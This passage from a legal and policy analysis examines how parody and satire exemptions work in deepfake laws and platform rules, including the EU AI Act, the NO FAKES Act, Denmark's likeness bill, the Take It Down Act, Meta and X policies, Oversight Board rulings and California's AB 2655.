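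The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it, and express humour or mockery. It rejected further conditions, including that people could reasonably attribute the parody to someone other than the original author. But it added that rights holders may object to their work being associated with a discriminatory message. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that national courts decide whether a parody is different enough and whether it is humorous or mocking.

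In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered pastiche, a related exception, in *CG and YN v Pelham GmbH and Other*, a dispute over music sampling. The court held that it is enough if a person familiar with the original work can recognise the pastiche. The maker's intention is not decisive, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*.

Copyright law therefore accepts a pastiche that only insiders recognise, whereas the AI Act's lighter duty applies only when the satire is evident to those who see it. This difference makes sense because the copyright exceptions limit what the owner of the original can forbid, and the owner is not much worse off if a stranger misses the reference. Labels are meant to inform that stranger, so a satirist could win a copyright case over the fake bulletin and still have to put an "AI" icon on it.

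The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, protects satire as free expression. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), it found that Austrian courts had violated an artists' association's freedom of expression by forbidding it to exhibit a painting that put photographs of public figures' faces on painted bodies in sexual positions. The court described satire as artistic expression and social commentary that "naturally aims to provoke and agitate" by exaggerating and distorting reality, and said that courts must examine any interference with it particularly carefully. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court repeated that principle in a later broadcasting case (VwGH (2016)).

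The painting resembled a crude deepfake, but nobody could have taken it for a record of real events. Even the dissenting judges agreed that it was not meant to portray reality. Like *Hustler* in the United States, the case therefore supports strong protection for obvious satire but gives less support to the maker of a deadpan bulletin. A labelling duty also interferes much less with expression than a ban on exhibiting a work, so a state should find it easier to justify. A heavy fine for leaving the icon off an obvious joke would be easier to challenge.

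### Objections to the rule

Before the guidelines appeared, Barata Mir (2025) objected in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* that legislators had presented as "evident" something that often is not. The paper, published by the technology industry group CCIA, argues for reading the satirical and creative categories broadly because Article 50(4) affects political speech. It also recommends generally avoiding prominent marks on the content itself. People may take a label as a sign that the maker meant to mislead them, which could discredit activists and critics who use AI openly. Barata Mir accepts that this needs more evidence.

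Broadcasters were more concerned about the definition of a deepfake. In June 2026 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, and several groups of private media companies wrote to the Commission about its draft guidelines. They warned that the definition would force them to label so much non-deceptive content that viewers would stop noticing the labels, according to the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). They asked the Commission to exclude fictitious content that is not deceptive and not to require continuous labelling. Reed Smith reports that the final guidelines did not narrow the definition.

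The European Commission accepts that labels can affect freedom of expression and the arts, which is why the lighter duty exists. But it argues that satirical deepfakes still carry risks of misinformation and manipulation, so the categories must be strict.

The Commission is right about ambiguous satire. If the categories were as broad as Barata Mir proposes, the least visible labels would go to the clips that viewers are most likely to misunderstand. The broadcasters have a better case on the definition, because counting every foreseeable viewer who might be fooled brings in much harmless material. The broad definition covers more of satirists' jokes, and the strict categories give fewer of those jokes the lighter duty. However, satirists usually only have to add an icon, which is a modest burden compared with a ban or California's label.

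### Other people's rights, fines and enforcement

A labelled deepfake can still be unlawful. The lighter duty is subject to safeguards for other people's rights, and the European Commission warns that satirists can't use it to excuse breaches of data protection or copyright law. Someone who clones a living politician's voice needs a legal basis for using that voice as personal data, and must also comply with national laws on a person's image and voice. Criminal law on sexual images also applies to deepfakes, with or without a label.

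Failing to label a deepfake can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever figure is lower. A satirical website with an annual turnover of €400,000 could therefore be fined at most €12,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate or negligent.

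National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, do most of the enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office has a limited role. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, so a satirist's political opponents could complain in large numbers. But unlike a viewer's lawsuit under AB 2839, a complaint goes first to an official who can dismiss it. Authorities in the 27 countries may well disagree about which deepfakes are "evidently" satirical.

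In an August 2026 review of the rules, Reed Smith said that market surveillance authorities had yet to begin enforcing Article 50, and that scrutiny of synthetic media was coming mainly from consumer and data protection authorities. The Commission has said it will review its guidelines in light of enforcement and any rulings by the Court of Justice.

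## Parody in likeness and sexual deepfake laws

Election deepfake laws mainly protect voters from being deceived. Likeness laws protect people's control over the use of their face and voice, and sexual deepfake laws protect people from being shown in intimate situations without their consent. Either harm can occur even if every viewer knows the content is fake. An "AI" icon may therefore stop viewers from believing a deepfake without helping a person who objects to appearing in one at all.

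If a company clones an actor's voice for a commercial and announces at the start that the voice is artificial, nobody is deceived, but the actor still loses a fee and the choice of what to endorse. The injury from a fake nude image is more personal. A caption saying that AI made the image does little to help a woman whose colleagues are passing it around, because they have still seen her as if undressed.

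A likeness law therefore can't rely on a disclaimer to reconcile satire with the interest it protects. It also needs a parody exemption more than an election law does. Even without an exemption, an election law doesn't cover fakes that nobody would believe. But a right to control one's likeness, with no exceptions, would let politicians veto any realistic imitation of themselves, and people seldom consent to being mocked. In *Hustler v. Falwell*, the Supreme Court refused to give public figures a similar veto over a magazine parody that nobody believed.

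### The parody exclusion in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill sponsored by US senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. The current text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), applies to any "digital replica", which it defines as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation of an identifiable person in a recording or image where they did not appear, or where someone has changed the fundamental character of their appearance. A replica does not have to deceive anyone to meet this definition. The right would cover politicians as well as singers and could last for up to 70 years after death.

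Coons and Blackburn's proposal explicitly provided that a disclaimer telling the public that a replica was unauthorised or AI-generated would not protect a defendant from liability.

The bill excludes replicas used "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" satire or parody, as well as commentary, criticism and scholarship. It defines none of these terms. "Bona fide" is presumably meant to stop people from claiming, only after a complaint, that a replica was a joke. "Public interest" is more worrying because a judge could read it as allowing courts to decide whether a joke was worth making, which the Supreme Court declined to do in *Campbell*.

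The Senate Judiciary Committee's text also excludes documentaries and biographical works, but not if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. It places no such limit on satire, so a sincere parody would remain lawful under this bill even if many viewers believed it. That makes sense in a law about control over one's likeness, since other laws deal with deception. The Harris video would probably qualify, because Kohls imitated a candidate to ridicule her. The word "PARODY" in his title would not be a defence by itself, but a court could treat it as evidence that he meant the video as parody.

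None of these exclusions applies if the replica depicts "sexually explicit conduct". The bill uses the definition in federal criminal law, which covers real or simulated sexual acts and lascivious displays of the genitals, but not all nudity.

### Removal before a court decides

Under the bill, a politician who disliked a video would rarely need to sue. They could send the platform a signed notice stating a good-faith belief that the replica was unauthorised and that no exclusion applied. To keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the video as soon as feasible. Sites that host user uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints to find and remove later uploads of the same file. A fingerprint match shows that two files are the same, but not whether the second person posted the file to criticise it.

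The satirist could send a counter-notice, but would have to sign it by hand in front of a notary, while the complaint needs only an electronic signature. They would also have to explain under penalty of perjury which exclusion applied, provide contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform could then restore the video after waiting at least 14 days, but would not have to. If the complainant sued in the meantime, the video would stay down.

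If Harris had complained about the video on 26 July 2024, the day Kohls posted it, and Kohls had found a notary that afternoon, YouTube still could not have restored the video before 9 August without risking its protection. By then, Musk's copy had already spread widely.

The financial incentives also favour removal. A platform that followed the procedures in good faith but wrongly left a replica online would owe at least $25,000 per work, and one that had not could owe up to $750,000. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text limits damages for a registered platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but has no equivalent limit for a platform that recognised a realistic replica and reasonably thought it was parody.

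An individual who lost in court would owe at least $5,000 and the other side's legal fees. A satirist who won would recover legal fees only if the court found that the complainant had not sued in good faith. Complainants could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify whoever posted the video, so an anonymous satirist might be exposed before a judge had considered whether the video was satire.

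Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to earlier versions of the bill on these grounds. They argued that a parody exclusion does little to help people who cannot afford to invoke it in court.

The sponsors have a partial answer. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Blackburn's office, says they added the counter-notice procedure in May 2026 "to better protect Americans' free speech rights". It also cites the exclusions based on the First Amendment. The RIAA, the trade body for American record companies, supports the bill and says such safeguards match the White House's legislative framework for AI. That framework calls for "clear exceptions for parody, satire" and other protected expression, and asks Congress to prevent people from abusing likeness rights to stifle speech.

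The bill also punishes false complaints, which is a better answer. Someone who knowingly misrepresents that no exclusion applies would owe at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the question in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. But a politician might sincerely believe that a cruel joke is not "bona fide" satire. The same penalty also applies to counter-notices, so a comedian unsure of the law might reasonably decide not to send one.

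The objection is therefore largely right, but the fix would be fairly simple. Under the equivalent procedure in US copyright law, a platform that wants full protection must restore the material within 14 business days of a valid counter-notice unless the complainant sues. The sponsors could adopt that rule and shorten the wait for political speech.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill with this text on 18 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), and it went on the Senate calendar six days later. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked Blackburn's bill on 30 September, which any senator can do when a sponsor seeks to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The dispute continued in November, and the bill has not become law.

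### Denmark's exception and its limit

Denmark's government wants to add a similar right to the country's Copyright Act. People would need consent to share realistic digital imitations of someone's personal characteristics, such as their face or voice. The protection would last 50 years after the person's death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to Mondaq, it would apply only to making an imitation public, so a comedian could still make one in private.

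The Danish exception covers imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism. It does not apply if an imitation amounts to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exception and limit in the bill the government introduced in October.

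Deception therefore matters in Denmark in a way that it does not under the NO FAKES Act. The right does not depend on whether anyone believes the imitation, but a satirist can lose the exception if people believe it and the consequences are serious enough. A deepfake of the prime minister announcing a tax on bicycle bells should be safe, even if a few viewers believe it. But a deepfake of the prime minister telling voters that polling stations had closed early could endanger their right to vote, and the maker's comic purpose would not preserve the exception.

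The limit becomes less clear when the person in danger is the politician. A politician shown confessing to corruption could say that the false words seriously endangered their reputation, which much satire is meant to damage. Justitia, a Danish think tank, warned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation" and that the limit could create uncertainty about satire. A member of parliament raised this concern with the culture minister in a question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, and also asked whether the government had documented any cases in which deepfakes had threatened Danish democracy.

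When the parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, the Danish Ministry of Culture promised that people could still share familiar kinds of satire. But the ministry has also acknowledged that the ban may cover some caricatures, depending on their content and context. That description of the exception is accurate, but it gives cartoonists little help in deciding what to publish.

Performers would get a separate right against realistic imitations of their performances. The 2025 draft published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, made this right subject to the Copyright Act's ordinary exception for parody, caricature and pastiche, which has no misinformation clause. The draft could therefore have protected a parody of a singer's performance more firmly than a parody of a minister's speech, a difference that is hard to justify.

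The law is not yet in force. The government first planned to start it on an earlier date and then on 1 July 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, now hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Stampe experienced the problem herself when somebody turned a photograph of her into a video without her consent.

In March 2026, Cyprus's parliament created a right against deepfakes of a person's physical characteristics, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. The law uses the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, so it would not cover an obvious fake, even if the person depicted objected. It therefore gives people less control over their likeness than a law that also covered obvious fakes, but leaves satirists more room.

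### The Take It Down Act

Legislators have left much less room for parody in laws on sexual deepfakes. Kammer (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* that the European Parliament voted in June 2026 to ban AI applications for making such deepfakes. The EU's lighter labelling requirement for evidently satirical works does not exempt anyone from a ban.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The law has exceptions for matters such as police work, legal proceedings and medical treatment, but none for parody or satire.

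The definition of the crime nevertheless leaves out most caricature. An AI-made image counts only if a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable" from an authentic one, so a drawing of a naked senator is not a crime under the Act, however insulting. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it.

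Lead sponsor Ted Cruz and other supporters of the Act cited its realism requirement to argue that it would not chill lawful speech. This is a good argument about the crime, because a satirist who wants to show a politician naked can draw the politician instead, and the drawing can usually make the same criticism.

The Act's removal system has weaker safeguards. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The removal provision omits the conditions about public concern and harm, gives the uploader no right to send a counter-notice, and sets no penalty for false reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would remove lawful satire and journalism because they would not have time to check. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse,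 supported making publication a crime but feared that people would misuse the removal system. Donald Trump added to these concerns in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself.

Fast removal is easier to defend for intimate images than under the NO FAKES Act. If a platform takes two weeks to consider a complaint about an intimate image, most of the harm will already have happened, and a later judgment can't undo it. A satirist whose work is taken down for two weeks is also harmed, but the work can be restored. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and added an appeal after removal. This would do little harm to real victims, because their images would stay down during the appeal.

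### Minnesota's law on nudification tools

A Minnesota law, separate from the state's election deepfake law, bans "nudification" technology, meaning software that makes fake nude or sexual images of real people. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use its service for this purpose.

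Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, sued over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" in July 2026, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months before asking for urgent relief. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) notes that Frank did not decide the central free speech claims, although the US Justice Department had largely supported xAI on them. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a federal appeals court has put the law on hold. Kosseff wrote in November that the appeals court's review might settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable.

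The litigation has therefore produced no ruling on satire. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Frank as calling the harm from these tools "undisputed" and writing that xAI did not contest the state's interest in curbing "photorealistic sexualized images". This suggests the parties will argue about how the state may pursue that interest. It does not indicate how a court would treat a satirist who published such an image, because the law penalises technology companies, not the people who use their products.

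The law could still affect satirists indirectly. In an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), Kosseff described it as "basically strict liability", since a company can be fined even if it did not know about the use or tried to prevent it. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to refuse all requests of this kind, and they cannot argue in their defense that a user was joking. Kosseff asked whether this would chill use of the technology more widely.

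He also pointed out that the company is liable even if the person in the image consented. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people should control their own likeness, since control includes the ability to give permission. The state can reply that a company has no reliable way to check consent, but the rule still prohibits more than is needed to prevent the injury. This gives xAI a better argument than satire does.

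### When ridicule becomes intimate abuse

These laws do not cover an unrealistic sexual caricature of a politician, however offensive it is. Suppose a cartoonist draws a finance minister naked in bed with a bank manager, to suggest that the minister serves the banks. The drawing is not "highly realistic", so it is not a digital replica under the NO FAKES Act, and nobody could mistake it for an authentic image under the Take It Down Act. Denmark's bill covers only realistic imitations. The European Court of Human Rights has also protected a painting of public figures in sexual positions.

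If someone used AI to make a photorealistic video of the same minister having sex with the bank manager and captioned it "Satire", the NO FAKES Act's parody exclusion would not apply, and the caption would be no defence. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors would have to prove that the images were indistinguishable from authentic ones. The maker could argue that an image must be "viewed as a whole" and that the caption was part of it, but a caption beside the video would help less than one inside it. The maker might also say that the minister's ties to banks are a matter of public concern, but the Act refers to what the image depicts, which is a sexual encounter that never took place.

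In July 2025, *South Park* ended an episode with a mock public service announcement in which a realistic AI-made Donald Trump walks through a desert and strips naked. A deliberately absurd cartoon detail on the body made the scene hard to mistake for authentic footage. The scene ridiculed Trump's vanity and showed no sexual act, so the NO FAKES Act's parody exclusion would probably have covered it. A platform asked to remove a clip of the scene would still have had only 48 hours to assess it.

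Parody exemptions should not cover images that realistically show a real person's exposed body, or the person in a sexual act, without their consent. Such an image causes much the same injury whether or not its maker was joking, and holding public office is not consent. A rule based on realism and explicitness is also safer than one based on offensiveness, which would have covered *Hustler*'s mock advertisement about Jerry Falwell.

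This line will sometimes prohibit sincere satire, and an American court would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows that. But states have a stronger case for sexual deepfake laws than California and Hawaii had for their election deepfake laws. Judges struck those laws down partly because people could answer a false video with the truth. A correction can persuade voters that a candidate never said something, but it can't restore the privacy of someone thousands have seen apparently naked.

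The hardest cases are images that are realistic and suggestive but not explicit. If the AI video showed the minister and the bank manager fully clothed, kissing over dinner, the Take It Down Act would not apply and the NO FAKES Act would treat the video like any other satire. In Denmark, the minister could argue that viewers would believe the affair was real and that the video seriously endangered the minister's reputation. Most of the harm would come from that false belief, so a clear label would help the minister in a way it could not help someone shown naked.

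## How platforms treat parody and satire

Political deepfakes usually reach their audience through social media companies, which decide whether to remove or label them. Because American platforms are private companies, they can restrict satire much more than a state could. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mostly labels AI content instead of removing it, and its rules on misinformation and AI labels contain no exemption for satire. X prohibits only deceptive fakes and has detailed rules for parody accounts.

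### Meta's rules

Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta removes false claims in only a few categories, including claims likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm and claims likely to interfere with voting, such as a wrong polling date. Meta says it does not ban misinformation in general partly because people often say untrue things as humour or satire, and gives the example of someone who posts that their husband has won "Husband of the Year". The policy does not exempt satire from the categories Meta does remove.

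That could affect some political jokes. Meta's list of voting falsehoods includes misinformation about "whether a candidate is running or not", so a satirical deepfake of a candidate quitting the race would fall within the wording. The satirist would have to rely on a reviewer judging it unlikely to affect anyone's vote. But there is a good reason for the rule, since a voter who believes such a video may stay at home, whatever its maker intended. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician Facebook left online* reports that in 2025 an AI-generated video appeared to show Catherine Connolly, who later won Ireland's presidential election, withdrawing from the race.

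Meta has two further rules for realistic AI content that it does not remove. People who post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered must disclose this, and Meta may penalise them if they don't, but the rule does not cover still images. Meta may also put its own label on an image, video or recording if it judges that there is a "particularly high risk" of the content seriously misleading people about an important public issue. If the content is an advertisement, Meta can reject it.

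In July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from the list of things it removes to the list of things it labels, according to Čejková's comparison of earlier versions of the policy in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*. This helped satirists on the whole, since a labelled joke stays available. But neither labelling rule exempts them. A satirist who complies with the disclosure duty gets a label, while a hoaxer who ignores it gets one only if Meta notices.

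### X's rules and parody accounts

X's *Authenticity* policy (April 2025) prohibits sharing manipulated media "as authentic" if the alteration fundamentally changes its meaning and the media could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. Examples include overdubbed audio and AI simulations of real people. X allows manipulated media shared "in non-deceptive ways", and it may take no action if it can't reliably tell whether something is misleading.

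Because the rule depends on how a post presents the media, the same file can comply with X's rules in one post and break them in another. This resembles the Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's law. Someone who posts a video with "parody" in the title is not sharing it as authentic, but someone who drops the title and presents the words as a confession is. Elon Musk's caption on the Harris video, "This is amazing", is harder to classify because he didn't say whether the recording was real or fake.

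An older version of the rule, Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy*, did mention satire. It generally allowed memes and satire "provided these do not cause significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Protection therefore depended on the audience, and even a sincere satirist could lose it if too many people were fooled. The term "non-deceptive" is less clear, since it could refer to what the sharer intended or what viewers believed.

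X may not have meant to change anything. In its *California Terms of Service Report H2 2024*, X Corp. told the state that it had merged its authenticity policies "without removing or changing any current policy language", but the current policy lacks the sentence about satire. X may have dropped the sentence before the merger, or the report may have been wrong. Either way, satirists can no longer point to an explicit assurance.

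X treats parody accounts separately. An account may depict another person or organisation if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It has X's label for parody, commentary and fan accounts.
- Its profile picture is not identical to the target's.
- A word such as "parody" or "fake" comes at the beginning of its name.
- A similar word appears in its profile description.

A satirist who publishes under their own name, as The Babylon Bee does, does not need to meet these conditions. For accounts that depict someone else, X is stricter than New York or Vermont, which exempt parody without requiring a label. The rule about names is sensible because viewers see the name beside each post without opening the profile. But the name is lost when someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere.

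Enforcement is another problem. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic of AI-Generated War Footage* described accounts with names so long that readers see the word "parody" only if they click. X's rule already forbids this by requiring the word to come first in the name. X can order owners to edit non-compliant profiles and may suspend an account after a second violation.

In March 2026 X also began withholding advertising revenue from users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the AI. They lose their share for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026). The posts stay up. A satirist would therefore need to disclose the AI in a mock war report to keep that income, but could still publish it without a disclosure.

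The table sets out what these rules require of satirists.

| Rule | What it covers | Is satire exempt? | What a satirist must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: removal | False claims likely to contribute to imminent harm or interfere with voting | No written exemption | Avoid such claims |
| Meta: disclosure | Photorealistic video and realistic audio | No written exemption | Use Meta's disclosure tool |
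| Meta: high-risk label | Realistic media with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | No written exemption, but Meta has treated comic intent as a reason not to label | Nothing, because Meta decides |
| X: manipulated media | Fakes shared as authentic that could cause widespread confusion or serious harm | Not by name, but X allows non-deceptive sharing | Avoid presenting the fake as authentic |
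| X: parody accounts | Accounts that depict someone else | Yes, on conditions | Meet all four conditions |

### How a joke loses its context

The person who uploads a video knows best whether it is a joke, but Meta requires them to disclose only whether they made or altered it digitally. Some AI tools also embed information about a file's origin, using a technical standard called C2PA. Platforms can read this information automatically, and it can show that software made the video but not why someone made it.

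Meta seldom applies even its basic AI label to videos automatically. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its content decisions, found that a video got the standard "AI Info" label only if the uploader disclosed the AI or staff escalated the post to a policy team. Staff rarely escalated posts. The Board called this system "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content on the platform.

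A user's report does not show whether a post deceived them, since people who understand a joke may report it because they dislike it. X tries to limit this by prohibiting users from submitting large numbers of false or duplicate reports. Platforms also receive far more reports than their staff could study closely. X received 224,129,805 in the first half of 2024, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). That is about 1.2 million a day, although the total covers complaints of every kind from around the world.

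A human reviewer could read the caption, look at the account's other posts and see how commenters had reacted, but many reports never reach one. The Oversight Board criticised the labelling system in a case about an AI-generated video that purported to show war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. The post had more than 700,000 views, and several commenters had pointed out that the video was made with AI. The Board found that six users had reported the post, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers had reviewed it.

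When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta said the video needed no label. The Board disagreed, and it also asked about the accounts behind the page because it saw obvious signs of deception. According to the Board, Meta disabled three linked accounts for inauthenticity and engagement abuse only after this inquiry. That removed the video and the page, which had been eligible to earn money from viewers. Nobody in this case appears to have claimed that the video was satire, but similar information about an account would help a reviewer judge such a claim.

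### The Oversight Board and comic intent

The Board depends on Meta for funding but decides cases independently. Meta carries out the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond within 60 days.

Meta's rule on manipulated media was much narrower in February 2024, when its Oversight Board ruled on an altered video of Joe Biden. The original footage showed Biden giving his granddaughter an "I voted" sticker, but a Facebook user posted a version in May 2023 that was edited to make him appear to touch her inappropriately. Meta left it up because its definition of a deepfake covered only altered speech, according to AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024). The Board upheld that decision but wanted Meta to label such videos. Feiner reported in The Verge that the Board called the policy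 "incoherent" and thought it focused too much on whether someone had used AI and too little on the harm. Meta's move towards labels that July was broadly in line with this advice.

The Board has since found several times that Meta does not use those labels enough. In November 2025 it agreed that Meta could leave up a manipulated video about former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, but said Meta should have given it a high-risk label. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025).

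Two cases from 2026 are more relevant to satire because Meta relied on comic intent in both. The first involved an eight-second AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then the leader of the Hungarian opposition, losing his temper about campaign robocalls. Its caption referred to a real interview Magyar had walked out of, and said the video showed why he was "raging". Hundreds of users reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) that the video "seems intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to create a particularly high risk of deception.

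The Oversight Board selected this case in April 2026 but never decided it, because the user deleted the post. Magyar was prime minister by the time the Board announced this on 12 May (*Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026). The lack of a decision was unfortunate, since the video was plausibly satire. It exaggerated a politician's temper, and the subject was fairly trivial.

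In the second case, Meta used almost the same words about a video that was much harder to defend as a joke. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an AI-generated clip of a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape, because white people did that too. The album with the clip also included a protest video with apparently fake audio and a seemingly genuine photograph of the councillor at a protest. Its caption accused her of tax evasion without giving evidence, according to Meta's case notice on the video (2026). Meta does not mention the uploader claiming that the clip was a joke, so it seems to have inferred the comic intent itself.

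The councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed when it stayed up. No human at Meta reviewed the video until the Oversight Board asked about it. On 17 September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. The majority added that if the video had not broken that rule, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label.

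Meta's reasoning in these cases is weak because a maker's wish to be funny does not show that viewers knew it was a joke. It is especially weak for a local councillor, because people who have never heard a councillor speak can't easily tell that a sentence is out of character. Viewers who noticed that the sound did not quite match the speaker's face might equally have blamed a poor recording. The genuine photograph also made the fake more credible.

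The Board's members disagreed about the remedy. One minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's alleged views, not refugees as a group, and that political speech deserved more protection from removal. Another thought a high-risk label would be too restrictive and preferred the ordinary "AI Info" label. A third would have allowed removal as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels. That concern is understandable, but labelling more videos would be a better remedy, because removal would penalise satirists for Meta's poor labelling.

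Meta's Oversight Board recommended wider use of high-risk labels, measures to reduce the spread of deceptive AI content, and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it. It also asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). The Board made nine recommendations in all, and on the same day it ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The video was a real news interview altered so that the campaigner appeared to hold an official health post and give health advice, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026).

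In the Magyar case, EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, argued that Meta should label content whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public. This lower threshold would probably lead Meta to label more satire. But an "AI Info" label is a small burden compared with removal, and the present threshold lets Meta leave a convincing fake unlabelled because it thinks the fake was meant as a joke.

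### Evidence of mistakes in both directions

These cases are good evidence that Meta sometimes fails to act on harmful fakes, including ones it mistook for comedy. They don't show how often this happens, because the Board hears only a few cases and chooses ones that raise difficult or important questions. The councillor's case is not a clear example of a false parody claim, because Meta does not say in its own account that the uploader claimed parody.

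These cases are almost no help in judging how often platforms wrongly remove satire, since Meta had left all of these posts up. The closest example is the councillor's video, which the Board ordered Meta to remove. The majority's reading of the video is more persuasive than the minority's, because the joke works only if viewers accept its accusation against refugees. But if the minority was right that the video mocked a politician's supposed opinions, the Board ordered the removal of political ridicule, however ugly.

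Most of the argument about wrongful removal concerns incentives. Meta and X currently risk little by leaving up a post they are unsure about. In 2024, California passed a law that would punish them for leaving such a post up but not for taking it down, which would give them a reason to remove more satire.

### California's AB 2655

AB 2655, the companion to California's law on election deepfakes, applied to online platforms with at least a million users in the state. They had to let Californians report deceptive election content, respond within 36 hours, and take no more than 72 hours to remove or label anything that qualified. The removal duty covered the 120 days before an election and, for some content, the 60 days after it. The labelling duty began six months before the election. Platforms also had to remove copies of content they had already taken down.

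The law exempted "materially deceptive content that constitutes satire or parody" without requiring a label. Its text was more permissive than that of AB 2839, which required a disclaimer. But the legislature did not define either term, and platform staff would have had to apply the exemption within three days, before any court had considered the matter.

X Corp. gave several examples of how hard this would be. In March 2023, Eliot Higgins used AI to make pictures of police arresting Donald Trump. The pictures might be satire, political commentary or a demonstration of the software's abilities. A Republican advertisement from the same spring used AI to depict imagined disasters in a second Biden term, and a legislative analysis had cited it as an example of AI misinformation. X chose these examples to help its case, but they are real posts of a kind that platforms receive all the time.

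Candidates, election officials, elected officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order removal or labelling if they disagreed with a platform's decision. The law gave satirists no equivalent way to get a wrongly removed video restored. Judge Mendez accepted the platforms' argument that this imbalance would encourage them to "censor too much".

That prediction is plausible, but X probably exaggerates the pressure in its brief. Platforms had to remove or label content only if they knew that it qualified or recklessly disregarded that fact. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the law provided for court orders but not damages. A company could have left up an obvious joke and waited to see whether anyone sued. But few companies would want to pay lawyers to defend a borderline joke in a stranger's video.

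### The Section 230 ruling and the appeal

On 5 August 2025 Mendez ruled for X and the video platform Rumble under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services, without deciding whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that the satirists had also won, but the judgment of 20 August covered only the platforms. On 28 August the satirists accepted a promise from the state officials not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 protects, so the court did not rule on their claims.

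Under Ninth Circuit precedent, Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from someone else. California disputed only whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers.

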